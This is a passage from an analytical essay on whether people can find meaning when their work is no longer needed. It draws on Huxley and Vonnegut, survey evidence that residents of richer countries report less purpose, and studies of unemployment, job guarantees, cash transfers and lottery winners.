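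John asks why the government does not make everyone an Alpha. Mond replies that it once tried this on Cyprus. The Controllers cleared the island, settled 22,000 Alphas there with enough farm and factory equipment, and left them to manage their own affairs. The settlers neglected the land, went on strike, and schemed to get or keep the good jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. After 19,000 had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that most people must belong to castes that do not mind dull work, and he claims that these castes are happier than the ones above them.

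The lower castes work seven and a half hours a day. Mond says three or four would be enough, but that when the government put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day, people grew restless and took much more soma. His government has therefore shelved thousands of labour-saving plans. It could synthesise all its food, but it keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer. Mond says this is for the workers' own sakes, but he also worries that any change might make society less stable.

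Neither experiment supports as much as Mond claims, and the reader has only his word for the results. The government had prepared every settler on Cyprus for an Alpha's life, so their revolt shows at most that people prepared this way will not accept an Epsilon's. The Controllers also did not try the obvious remedy of letting machines do the dull jobs, although the Inventions Office is full of suitable plans. In Ireland they gave free time to people they had conditioned to fill it with games, sex and soma, and they had banned Shakespeare and restricted science. They would have learned more by first raising a generation that knew how to use the time.

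Mond's farms resemble the bridge in Ilium, because both governments keep people busy with work that machines could do. The farm workers grow food that other people eat, but they make little difference, because the government could replace them whenever it liked. The main difference is how the workers feel. Vonnegut's government has not changed what people want, and they can see how little anyone needs them, whereas Huxley's has made people who enjoy the work and never ask whether it is necessary.

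### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers would call the Epsilons' liking for their work an adaptive preference, because it was shaped to fit the options they have. The classic example is the fox in Aesop's fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) distinguishes the fox's unconscious change of mind from deliberate manipulation by others, which is what happens to the Epsilons. Both cases raise doubts about treating satisfaction as proof that people are doing well.

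Suppose a woman has ten strong wishes and her society fulfils six of them. It can raise the share fulfilled from 60 to 100 percent either by fulfilling the other four or by making sure she no longer has them. The second way may take far fewer resources. If she then rates her life ten out of ten, we cannot tell from her rating which of the two happened.

Asking people about meaning would not solve the problem, because a government that can condition an Epsilon to enjoy operating a lift can also condition him to find it deeply worthwhile. He would then resemble a Sisyphus who has been given a passion for rolling boulders, except that the Epsilon's work is useful to other people. Mond could use conditioning to meet a national target for meaning, just as he could for satisfaction.

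Circumstances shape nearly all preferences, so that alone is not a good reason to reject one. Children get many of their tastes from their parents. A cellist who accepts that she will never join a great orchestra, and comes to love teaching, has adapted her preferences sensibly. But she knows what she gave up and could change her mind. Huxley's government chooses the job first, makes a person to suit it, and leaves that person unable to imagine much else.

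Asking what people would want if they were better informed works reasonably well for the cellist, but an Epsilon could not understand the information. Making him clever enough to understand it would turn him into a very different man. That man might hate operating a lift, but that would not prove that the job was bad for the Epsilon.

### Mond's reply

Mond thinks John is just squeamish. He says that "actual happiness always looks pretty squalid" compared with what people use to make up for misery, and that contentment has none of the glamour of a fight against misfortune. William James nearly conceded the same about his own reaction to Chautauqua. If the Epsilons are content, an outsider needs a better reason to object than that he dislikes looking at them.

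An objective list theorist could say that the Epsilons lack knowledge, achievement and love. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed deciding which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. Mond is one of the few who have. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", the films that audiences can feel, and he rather regrets giving up physics. But when he was offered a choice between continuing his research on an island and joining the Controllers' Council, he chose the council. His testimony supports the view that the Epsilons are missing something, but not the view that what they are missing matters more than their happiness.

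Another objection is that the government limited the Epsilons' minds to suit its own plans, when it could have made them into people with far more choices. This is harder for Mond to dismiss because it doesn't depend on showing that the Epsilons feel bad or even that their lives are going badly. But it is a charge against him, and it leaves open whether the Epsilons live well.

Their contentment is also no check on the government. If Mond made a terrible mistake about what is good for them, they would be just as happy, and probably nobody below him would object. At the front of the book, Huxley quotes the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who thought educated people might soon look for ways to avoid utopia and return to a society less "perfect" and more free. Even someone who cares only about happiness has a reason to value freedom, because free people can say when something has gone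 wrong.

A strict hedonist can accept this last point and still say that the Epsilons have the best lives if they have more pleasure and less pain than anyone else.

### What a novelist can show

Novelists can show that it makes sense to separate things that usually go together. Most people who lose a job also lose income, so it is hard to tell which loss hurts more. In *Player Piano*, people without meaningful work still have much of their material security, and the reader can consider what they lack. In *Brave New World*, people also have jobs and enjoyment, so a reader who still objects learns that he cares about more than pay, work and pleasure.

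Novels cannot show how often something would happen, because novelists decide the results. Huxley decided that the Irish would be miserable with more free time, and another novelist could have had them enjoy it. Novelists can also influence readers by choosing what to describe. Huxley fills his factories with identical dwarfish twins, and John compares some of them to maggots, so it is hard to separate an argument against the system from disgust at how its workers look.

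Vonnegut wrote in his foreword to *Player Piano* that the book was about "what could be". His account of Wanda is believable, but he could as easily have given her a choir to run and singers who relied on her. To learn how people in her position usually fare, researchers have to study real people who have lost their work or never needed to work.

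## Rich countries where people report less meaning

No real country provides for everyone as thoroughly as the governments of Ilium and the World State do, but some come fairly close. Swedes live long lives and have honest courts, and Sweden regularly ranks near the top in worldwide polls that ask people to rate their lives. Kenyans are much poorer and less satisfied. Yet Kenyans scored much higher than Swedes when researchers asked people in both countries whether they understood their purpose in life.

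Psychologists have found across many countries that people in richer ones tend to report less meaning in their lives. These surveys make it hard to believe that people's sense of purpose simply rises with their country's health, schooling and income, though they cannot establish that comfort destroys meaning.

### One question in 132 countries

In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014), the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 countries using the Gallup World Poll. In 2007, Gallup asked over 140,000 people, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" (Association for Psychological Science, *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*). It also asked how satisfied they were with their lives and whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. People in rich countries were much more satisfied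 with their lives but less likely to say that their lives had a purpose or meaning.

*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a review of research on the two, reports a correlation of −0.33 between average meaning and average life satisfaction across these countries. Correlations range from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no pattern) to 1 (they always rise together). This one is modest, so many countries could still be high on both or low on both. It is still surprising, because individuals who are satisfied with their lives also tend to find them meaningful, as Oishi notes of Americans.

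Oishi and Diener's main explanation is religion. People in poor countries are more religious, and once they took this into account, national wealth no longer had a significant link with meaning. Connor Wood, writing about the paper for the website Patheos, notes that Haiti, Senegal and Yemen were about equally poor, but people in Senegal and Yemen were more religious than Haitians and reported much more meaning. He also notes that among countries with similar incomes, people in the United States, Ireland and Kuwait reported more meaning than people in France or Hong Kong. More schooling, smaller families and a more individualistic outlook were also associated with less meaning, but none of these explained the link with wealth as well as religion did.

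Rich countries also had higher suicide rates, but the correlation was only 0.28, so national wealth accounts for about 8 percent of the variation between countries. Kuppens and Pollet (2014) point out in *Mind the level* that governments differ in how fully they record suicides, so even 8 percent may be too high. They add that within countries, poorer people are at greater risk. The suicide figures are therefore weak evidence that a lack of meaning is driving people in rich countries to suicide.

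### The Global Flourishing Study

Researchers now have more detailed data on meaning than answers to a yes-or-no question. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of a survey of 202,898 people, with nationally representative samples from 22 countries and territories. Gallup did most of the first round of interviews in 2023, and the researchers plan to survey the same people every year for five years. Income per head in the places surveyed ranges from $1,326 in Tanzania to $80,412 in the United States, according to *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*.

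The team's index of flourishing has two questions for each of six areas of life: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10, and their score is the average. For meaning, they rate how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, and how much they agree with the statement "I understand my purpose in life." The first of these questions is almost the same as the one in the British survey.

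The table shows each country's average answer to the purpose statement, from *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, and its average flourishing score with and without the questions about money. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the 22 countries.

| Country | Purpose | Flourishing without money | Flourishing with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.87 (1st) | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |
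| United States | 6.99 (18th) | 7.18 (15th) | 7.11 (12th) |
| Sweden | 6.65 (20th) | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| Japan | 5.67 (22nd) | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |

Kenya comes second for purpose, at 8.51. The researchers also ranked the countries on 47 indicators and identified each country's best and worst. Kenya's best include purpose and volunteering, while its worst include life satisfaction, housing and employment. Sweden shows almost the opposite pattern, doing best on freedom from discrimination and from money worries, while its worst indicators include hope and purpose.

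VanderWeele and colleagues call the negative relation between meaning and national income "particularly striking". There are exceptions. Israelis, who are fairly rich, average 8.44 for purpose, and people in Turkey report slightly less purpose than people in Hong Kong, who are much richer. The researchers chose the 22 countries for variety and practical reasons, not at random, so a different set might show a weaker pattern.

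An index made from other questions can also rank countries very differently. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 1.2 million people in 162 countries between 2009 and 2019, ranks New Zealand, Ireland and Australia highest for flourishing. On its 0-to-1 measure of purpose, Indonesia and the United States both score 0.79, and Iceland scores 0.83. So people in rich countries report less meaning when asked directly about meaning and purpose, but this may not hold for less direct measures.

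### Income and life satisfaction

People's ratings of their lives follow national income much more closely. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson asks whether the wealth that advanced AI might bring would make people happier. She compares average life satisfaction in the Gallup poll for 2019 to 2021 with the logarithm of national income per head, and finds a correlation of about 0.8. On this logarithmic scale, which the HDI also uses for income, an extra $1,000 goes with a much larger rise in life satisfaction in Kenya than in Sweden. *Economic development and emotional well-being* reports a similar correlation of 0.75 across 33 European countries, and one of 0.85 for how people feel from day to day.

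Stevenson sees no clear point at which more income stops raising life satisfaction. But in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, Proto and Rustichini (2013) find that satisfaction clearly rises with national income up to about $15,000 a head (in 2005 prices) and then levels off.

The wording of the question may also matter. Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder, with the best possible life at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. The Global Flourishing Study included this question, along with direct questions about how satisfied and how happy people were. Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* that the three questions may measure subtly different things. Indonesia had the highest average satisfaction of the study's 22 countries on the direct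 question, but ranked only 89th on the ladder in *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers earlier years and many more countries. Perhaps a ladder makes people think about rank and money. If so, it may explain some of the contrast between rich countries, where people report more satisfaction, and poor ones, where they report more meaning.

### Pride, boredom and ikigai

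Stevenson also looked at several Gallup questions that come closer to eudaimonic wellbeing, which asked people whether they had felt proud of something they did, been bored or done something interesting the day before. The answers had little relation to average national income. These questions are a useful check on the results for purpose, because people can say whether yesterday was boring without having a view on what life is for. The answers suggest that rich countries are no better than poorer ones at keeping people interested, but not that they are worse.

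She also describes a Japanese government survey, begun in 2024, about ikigai, an everyday word for what makes life worth living. A person's ikigai may be a job, a grandchild, a craft or a local festival. People rated their ikigai from 0 to 10. Those with higher incomes reported somewhat more, but income was linked much less strongly to ikigai than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community mattered much more than income. People with little ikigai were much more likely to do neither.

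The ikigai survey compares people in one country who answered in one language, so differences in translation cannot explain the result. The result also fits the idea that people need others to rely on them, since somebody may depend on a volunteer for a lift to hospital. But people who already feel that life is worth living may be more willing to volunteer, and people who are ill or depressed may be unable to. Researchers would have to follow people before and after they started volunteering to separate these explanations.

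*Happy Post-Modern Societies Face a Crisis of Meaning* (Krys, 2025) reports a result similar to Oishi and Diener's. It used data from 70 countries and found that people in "post-modern" societies are happy but have less sense of meaning and want more of it. The result is hard to judge so far, because the source is a short abstract for a conference poster that gives no figures and doesn't define a post-modern society. The wish for more meaning matters because people who hope for a great deal of it may mark their lives down for falling short. If two women have equally useful lives, the one who hopes for more meaning could give hers a six while the other gives hers a nine.

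### Rich countries and rich people

This pattern across countries does not show that a person who gets richer will find life less meaningful. Suppose that in a poor country 85 percent of the poorer half and 95 percent of the richer half say their lives have meaning, while in a rich country the figures are 65 and 75 percent. In both countries, people with more money are more likely to report meaning, but a smaller share of people report it in the rich country. Someone who inferred from the difference between the countries that richer people find less meaning would have it backwards, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

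Kuppens and Pollet reanalysed Oishi and Diener's data and found that people with higher incomes reported more meaning when national wealth, religion, age, sex and marital status were held constant. The relationship between education and meaning also reverses between countries and individuals. People in countries with more schooling reported less meaning in the Gallup data, yet in the Global Flourishing Study people with at least 16 years of education average 7.83 for purpose, compared with 7.65 for people with eight or fewer.

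If life in rich countries does reduce people's sense of meaning, the cause is probably something about the places where they live, rather than their own wealth or schooling. A Kenyan who wins the lottery can keep her church, her cousins and her neighbours, but all of these might change if the whole country became as rich as Sweden.

Even that is uncertain, because the surveys compare different countries at roughly the same time rather than following any country as it becomes rich. Swedes may have given modest answers about purpose even when they were poor farmers. Oishi and Diener recognised this and hoped to track countries over time. When the economist Richard Easterlin studied happiness, the two methods gave him different results. He found that people in rich countries were happier than people in poor ones, but that people did not become significantly happier as their own country's economy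 grew. Stevenson rejects the second finding, and economists still disagree about it, despite having far more data than anyone has on meaning. The Global Flourishing Study will help only a little, because few countries will change greatly in five years.

Age differences between the countries make the gap harder to explain. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people report less purpose on average than old people (7.33 at ages 18 to 24, and 7.88 at 80 and over). Based on age alone, we would expect Kenya to score lower than Sweden.

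### Belief and belonging

Religion is the most popular explanation for the gap, and a plausible one. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who attend services more than once a week average 8.49 for purpose, compared with 7.19 for those who never attend. VanderWeele and colleagues think it quite possible that the decline of religion is a large part of why people in rich countries report less meaning, but they say they cannot yet tell for certain.

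Sweden scores 2.22 points below Indonesia for purpose. People who attend religious services more than once a week score on average 1.30 points higher than people who never attend, so even if every Indonesian were in the first group and every Swede in the second, attendance would leave 0.92 points unexplained. This rough estimate assumes that attendance makes about the same difference in both countries, which may be wrong. Kuppens and Pollet found that a person's own religion and the religiousness of her country were both associated with more meaning. Perhaps even a lukewarm believer in a religious country has festivals to help with and neighbours who assume her life has a purpose.

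It would be useful to know whether belief or belonging matters more. Someone who believes that God has a plan for her can understand her purpose in life even if nobody relies on her. But a congregation also needs people to unlock the door, cook for funerals and sit with the sick, and these are meaningful roles in the sense used here. If the roles matter more than the belief, a rowing club or a food bank could provide some of them to people without religious beliefs. The Japanese results on volunteering give this some support, but the surveys mostly record how often people attend, not what they do there.

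In Oishi and Diener's data, people in rich countries were more likely to say they had friends or relatives they could count on in trouble, yet people reported less meaning in countries where more of them said this. Wood suspects the question is flawed. Having people to rely on may simply be different from having people who rely on you. Wanda Hagstrohm could have answered yes to the question, but she complained that nobody needed her.

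### What people mean by a high score

Comparing scores across languages is also risky. Translators have to find a phrase for "purpose in life" in every language, and people in some cultures avoid the top of any scale. Japan's scores are the hardest to interpret, because it comes last on more than a dozen indicators, from hope and gratitude to the wish to help. VanderWeele and colleagues doubt that a habit of choosing middling numbers fully explains this, because Japan does just as badly on yes-or-no questions. But modesty can affect yes-or-no answers too. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* argues that cultures also differ in how much happiness people consider ideal, and the same could be true of purpose.

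A person's score on the statement about purpose also may not reflect whether they have a meaningful role. A Swedish nurse may give herself a four because she doesn't think human lives have purposes to understand, but still have a meaningful role because she spends every working day doing things her patients badly need.

People who give high scores may be wrong about their lives too. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) suggests that people with little money cannot buy many of the things that make people happy, such as unusual experiences or help with chores, and so depend more on a sense of meaning, which people build partly in their own minds. If so, some of the purpose that poor people report may be a consolation for what they cannot buy. It would still do them good, but it would not be evidence that they have better roles.

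But their answers could also be accurate. A woman in a Kenyan village without piped water, a pension scheme or a nursery may have five people who depend on her to get through the week. Those services would make all of them better off, but they would also need one another less. Smaller families also make each person less needed, and Oishi and Diener found that people reported more meaning in countries where they had more children. This version of the worry best fits James's problem at Chautauqua, but these surveys can't test it because respondents weren't asked who would notice if they stopped doing what they do.

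We also can't learn much about a world without work from low scores in rich countries, because most adults there have jobs. Employment and volunteering are among Britain's best indicators in the Global Flourishing Study, while purpose is among its worst. Many British people therefore have recognised roles, paid and unpaid, but still feel unsure of their purpose. They may have the wrong kind of roles, or roles may contribute less to a sense of purpose than the ikigai survey suggests.

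### Keynes's permanent problem

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rich societies would face this difficulty within a hundred years. By then, he expected people in advanced countries to be four to eight times better off, and he thought a 15-hour working week might be enough. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom from economic worries to live "wisely and agreeably and well". He feared something like a general nervous breakdown, because people had evolved to struggle for a living.

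Keynes thought wealthy married women in Britain and America already showed the signs. In his view, they no longer needed to do their traditional tasks, such as cooking and mending, and did not enjoy them enough to do them anyway, but could not find anything better to do. Like James describing the workman on the building frame, he was writing about a life he had not lived, and he gave no evidence that these women were unhappy. They also had fewer rights and opportunities than their husbands, so wealth was not the only reason they were idle.

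The later history of housework is better evidence. Stevenson describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the need for it. At first women gained little free time, because people came to expect whiter shirts and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together spend now. But the work had become less necessary, and in 1963 Betty Friedan called the resulting emptiness "the problem that has no name". She wanted women to keep their vacuum cleaners and also have education, public life, creative work and jobs. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century.

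This is encouraging, because a large group of people lost much of their old role to machines and many found new ones. But they found them largely because employers needed workers. Friedan's answer would be less useful in a country where machines did the office work too.

Keynes was about right on income but badly wrong on hours, since most full-time workers still work more than twice the 15-hour week he imagined. Other economists have also questioned his picture of work. Edmund Phelps thinks Keynes overlooked how much people get from solving problems and trying new ideas in their jobs. If Phelps is right, a 15-hour week would be partly a loss, and some people who could afford it may be choosing longer hours for good reasons.

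Brink Lindsey, an American policy writer at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, took the title of his book *The Permanent Problem* (2026) from Keynes's phrase. He argues that rich countries have achieved mass plenty but have stalled on the way to mass flourishing. He describes three connected crises. Educated professionals have interesting work and fairly stable families, while much of the rest of the population has lost status, secure jobs and community. Innovation and growth have slowed. Politics has become too angry and distrustful to deal with either problem. Unlike some critics of consumer society, Lindsey thinks people need more wealth, together with stronger ties to one another.

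The surveys only partly support Lindsey's argument. They support the claim that wealth has not brought a greater sense of purpose, but not that people once had that sense and lost it. Some of the best evidence of decline comes from the United States. Stevenson reports that the time Americans spend with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, mostly before the pandemic, and that the share who are "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s. She partly blames the uneven distribution of income gains, which have gone mainly to people at the top, who get the least happiness from an extra dollar. On this view, some of what Lindsey attributes to a lack of community is due to that uneven distribution, though Stevenson worries about loneliness too.

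Someone who values freedom could also object that people chose much of what Lindsey regrets. Once greater wealth made it possible, they had fewer children, moved away from their parents and stopped going to church, and many were glad to. A daughter who had to stay at home to nurse her father was needed, but she may have preferred a flat in the city and a job she found a bit pointless. Lindsey can reply that each person chooses alone, and nobody can choose to live in a close community that everyone else has left.

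He suggests that people rely less on paid employment and produce more for themselves in households and neighbourhoods, from food and energy to the care of children and the old. Growing vegetables would have the same problem as Mr. Haycox's antiquated farm, since a supermarket can sell them for less and nobody would go hungry if the gardeners gave up. Child care is more promising, because a small boy whose neighbour meets him from school every day depends on her in particular and would be upset to find somebody else at the gate.

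## People who lost paid work or did not need it

Studies of people who have lost their jobs, or who could live comfortably without one, come much closer than national surveys to showing what happens to people when others stop needing their work. In the most famous of these studies, researchers from Vienna spent a winter during the Great Depression in a village where almost everybody had lost their jobs at the same time.

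### Marienthal

Marienthal had about 1,500 inhabitants, and nearly all of them depended on one large textile factory, which closed around 1930. Lazarsfeld, the sociologist who led a study of the town, reported that only eighty people still had work, and some of those were helping to close the factory. He had earlier been considering a study of how people use their leisure, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020), and the unemployed in Marienthal had little besides free time.

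The team collected its material in the winter of 1931/32 (Jeřábek 1997, *Marienthal*) and published its book the next year. Oeser (1939), in *The Marienthal investigation*, notes that the researchers approached the villagers through agencies set up for the study. They helped the villagers by collecting clothes for families and arranging free visits from a doctor. They also kept a file on each family, went through the library's records, asked people to fill in a timetable of their day, and timed them as they walked down the street.

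The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging the unemployed. The researchers watched from a window and counted how often 100 people stopped while walking along the main street. About two thirds of the men stopped at least twice, and only about one in ten did not stop at all. Many men could remember little to put on their timetables besides getting up, eating and going to bed, and one man's only entry for the late morning was that midday came round.

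The women walked faster and stopped less than the men. Many had lost factory jobs too, but the researchers called them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed", because they had homes to run on very little money and children to feed. Wanda Hagstrohm in *Player Piano* is in the opposite position, since machines do her housework while her husband keeps a job of sorts. Many of the women still wanted to go back to the factory.

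In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel concluded that long unemployment makes people apathetic, so that they stop using even the few opportunities they have left. As their opportunities shrink, they hope for less and then miss more of those that remain. Clavey (2019) places the study within Austrian Marxists' debates about the future of the working class, and a socialist would presumably have preferred to find anger rather than apathy. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, cite a 1938 review of more than 100 studies from the Depression, which similarly found that unemployment made people lose their confidence and sense of purpose and become apathetic rather than radical.

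But the villagers had lost their wages as well as their work. Benefits were low, and some families no longer received any. When the researchers sorted families by attitude, those they called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult, and those they called apathetic had about 19. The men on the main street may have walked slowly because they had nowhere to be, or because they were hungry and worried.

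### Jahoda and Fryer

Marie Jahoda later turned the first explanation into a theory. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four researchers at Google DeepMind, describes it alongside its main rival. Jahoda called earning a living the manifest purpose of a job, but thought that jobs also provide five latent benefits, which nobody intends: time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. For example, a factory owner who only wants cloth still gives a weaver set hours, the company of other weavers, and a part in making something none of them could make alone. Jahoda argued that unemployment distresses people mainly because they lose these benefits, which overlap with the four goods of work that Gheaus and Herzog describe.

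The psychologist David Fryer blamed the loss of the wage. He thought most of the psychological harm of unemployment came from losing control over the future, since a man who does not know whether he can pay the rent in March cannot sensibly plan anything for June. Fryer would have expected the men of Marienthal to find plenty to do if they had a decent, secure income, while Jahoda would have expected them to eat better but remain aimless.

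Peter Creed and Stephen Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of well-being, which favours Fryer's account. But status, time structure and collective purpose also helped to predict well-being, so his account was not enough. Social contact and regular activity did not help to predict it. The study has a serious limitation because it measured everything at one time, so it cannot rule out that depression made people worry more about their bills and see less structure in their days.

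Chan and colleagues describe European surveys in which unemployed people saw their friends and families about as much as employed people did, and sometimes more. They did give up clubs and outings that cost money. The result for social contact is less odd than it looks, because most people apparently have company outside work.

### Work or the same money in a refugee camp

The clearest way to test Jahoda's view against Fryer's is to give some people work and others the same money without work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs and many have nothing to do.

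The Joint Data Center's summary of the experiment, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, describes three groups. One group did survey work for about three days a week over eight weeks and earned $5.30 a week. Another received $5.30 a week just for answering a weekly questionnaire. The control group received $0.60 for answering the same questionnaire. The researchers assigned whole blocks of the camps to each group, according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such trials. They designed the work for both men and women, whether or not they could read. It had a clear objective, kept people busy at several points in the day and brought them into contact with others outside the home, as Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps* explains.

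By the end, people in the work group were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than those in the control group. They were also less stressed, more satisfied with their lives and less likely to feel physically ill, and they did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Work improved mental health four times as much as the cash did. In the 2021 version of the paper by Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, cash alone did not improve wellbeing, and the benefits of work were concentrated among men.

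The researchers then asked the workers whether they would carry on for a while without pay, and 66 percent agreed. (The Joint Data Center reports that 69 percent agreed to one more week.) Most of these people still preferred the unpaid work when the charity offered them an easy activity instead. This is impressive given how poor people there are, though some may have hoped that another week would lead to more paid work.

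These results are hard to explain with Fryer's account, because both groups had the same income for the same eight weeks. They do not fit Jahoda's perfectly either. The researchers found little evidence that being with other people, or the work's usefulness to the community, explained the benefit. People with work also did not spend the rest of their day differently. They did feel more valuable to their families than people who were given the same amount in cash, so earning the money seems to have mattered to them beyond the income itself.

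The experiment shows that work can do people a great deal of good that money does not. But people can feel useful without being useful, and the experiment lasted only two months, in a camp where even a dull job must have been a welcome change. A Dane with a pension and a garden might respond quite differently.

### A job guarantee in Marienthal

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner helped to design the scheme as an experiment. They paired the first 62 participants by age, sex, education, health and other characteristics, then randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, two months after the first group was due to start work and while the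 second was still waiting.

Participants had about eight weeks of training. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most of those who found jobs through the scheme worked for a new social enterprise. They looked after children, restored furniture, tended public gardens, helped old people with daily tasks and refurbished the local museum. Participants could also propose projects. They could turn a job down without losing their benefits, but nobody did.

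The first group reported higher wellbeing than the second, 0.73 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first group also scored higher on an index of the latent and manifest benefits of work, based on Jahoda's ideas, with 0.675 against 0.568. The table shows the parts of that index, and its last column gives the chance of a difference at least as large in the same direction if the scheme had no effect.

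| Part of the index | First group | Second group | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.641 | 0.442 | 0.199 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.753 | 0.615 | 0.138 | 0.029 |
| Activity | 0.667 | 0.555 | 0.111 | 0.057 |
| Social interaction | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.085 | 0.123 |
| Collective purpose | 0.616 | 0.553 | 0.063 | 0.157 |
| Time structure | 0.721 | 0.670 | 0.050 | 0.173 |

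Kasy and Lehner think the results confirm Jahoda's insights, which seems a little generous. Money worries, which are Fryer's explanation, improved most and account for nearly a third of the rise in the index. Time structure, which had struck the original researchers most, improved least. Only 21 people in one group and 22 in the other answered these questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on time structure or sense of purpose. The first group had spent only about half its days since the scheme began in employment, so the effect of having a job may be about twice as large as these figures.

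This experiment also could not separate the effect of work from the effect of money, because participants' average income rose from €888 to €1,280 a month. The refugee camp study gives better evidence on that question. The Austrian scheme adds evidence from a rich country with unemployment benefits, over a longer period. A year later, participants still scored 0.13 higher on the index than similar unemployed people in three nearby towns, although only 30 percent of the people researchers approached in those towns answered the survey.

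In February 2021, the people still waiting for their jobs had barely begun their training, but they already rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did. Knowing that somebody had a place for them may have been enough, or perhaps they were just looking forward to the wages.

The scheme also shows that a government can create useful work, rather than have people stand around a hole in the road as in Vonnegut's Ilium. Old people in Gramatneusiedl needed someone with the time to help them with their shopping. By the end of 2022 the scheme had cost an extra €388 a month per participant, and participants' incomes had risen by €390.

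### A thousand dollars a month

In the largest recent American trial of unconditional cash payments, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or modest incomes in Texas and Illinois (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024). A randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month for three years, and the others received $50 a month. The larger payment added about 40 percent to the average household's previous income of about $29,900 a year.

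Most people carried on much as before. In the 2025 revision of the paper, the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points, and participants worked one to two hours less a week. The fall was 2.0 points in the first version, according to Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024). Participants spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else. The researchers ruled out even small increases in time spent on child care, exercise or self-improvement. Younger participants may have studied a little more, but the evidence is weak.

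Other trials had different results for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised American pilots with published results on jobs. On average, the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points. Many of the individual results are imprecise, however, because only four of the pilots gave the money to 500 people or more.

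People who received $1,000 a month reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but by the second it had fallen back to the level of the control group. Money with no work attached did not make them lastingly happier, which fits the results from the refugee camp. The extra hour or two of leisure a week did not make them less happy either, but most of them still had jobs or were looking for one. Nobody could safely retire on $12,000 a year that was due to stop in 2023, so the trial is evidence about people with slightly more freedom to work less, and very little evidence about people who never need to work again.

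### Losing a job in Denmark

Losing a job can raise people's risk of dying even in a generous welfare state that protects their incomes. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen studied Danish workers whose plants had closed. Closures help isolate the effects of job loss, because a whole plant rarely closes on account of one worker's drinking or poor health. Chan and colleagues report that the study found a 79 percent higher risk of dying in the year the workers lost their jobs. If 20 in every 10,000 such workers would normally die in a year, an increase of that size would raise the number to about 36. Twenty years later the risk was still 11 percent higher. Suicides, traffic deaths and alcohol-related illnesses all rose.

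These figures show that job loss still does harm where public services are good. Money may still matter, because benefits in Denmark replace only part of a wage and a family may have to sell its house. A comparison of plant closures in the United States and Europe found that depression rose almost four times as much among the American workers. American workers with savings coped better than those without, while savings made no clear difference in Europe. Fryer would expect roughly this pattern, though attitudes to work also differ between the two places.

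Unemployed people rate their lives lower than people with jobs do, but some research finds that they feel about as cheerful over an average day. They enjoy some activities less, but they do not have to spend eight hours at work, which many people like less than almost anything else. A government that tracked only daily mood could therefore miss much of the harm done by job losses.

### Lottery winners and retirees

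Unemployed people are by definition looking for work, so it is unsurprising that they are unhappy without it. Chan and colleagues compare them with people who have more choice about whether to work.

Lottery winners are the best-known example of people who may not need paid work. In studies from the United States and Sweden, between 85 and 89 percent kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was a little under $400,000 in today's money, which few people could live on for life. But in one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners were more likely to keep working if they were younger, if work was central to how they saw themselves, or if they had rewarding jobs.

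Lottery winners often used the money to make their jobs more bearable. Some Swedes took a few weeks' unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. So the figures do not show that people would choose a full working week for its own sake, let alone that they would choose just any job. Winners may also keep their jobs out of habit, or because their friends are at work during the week.

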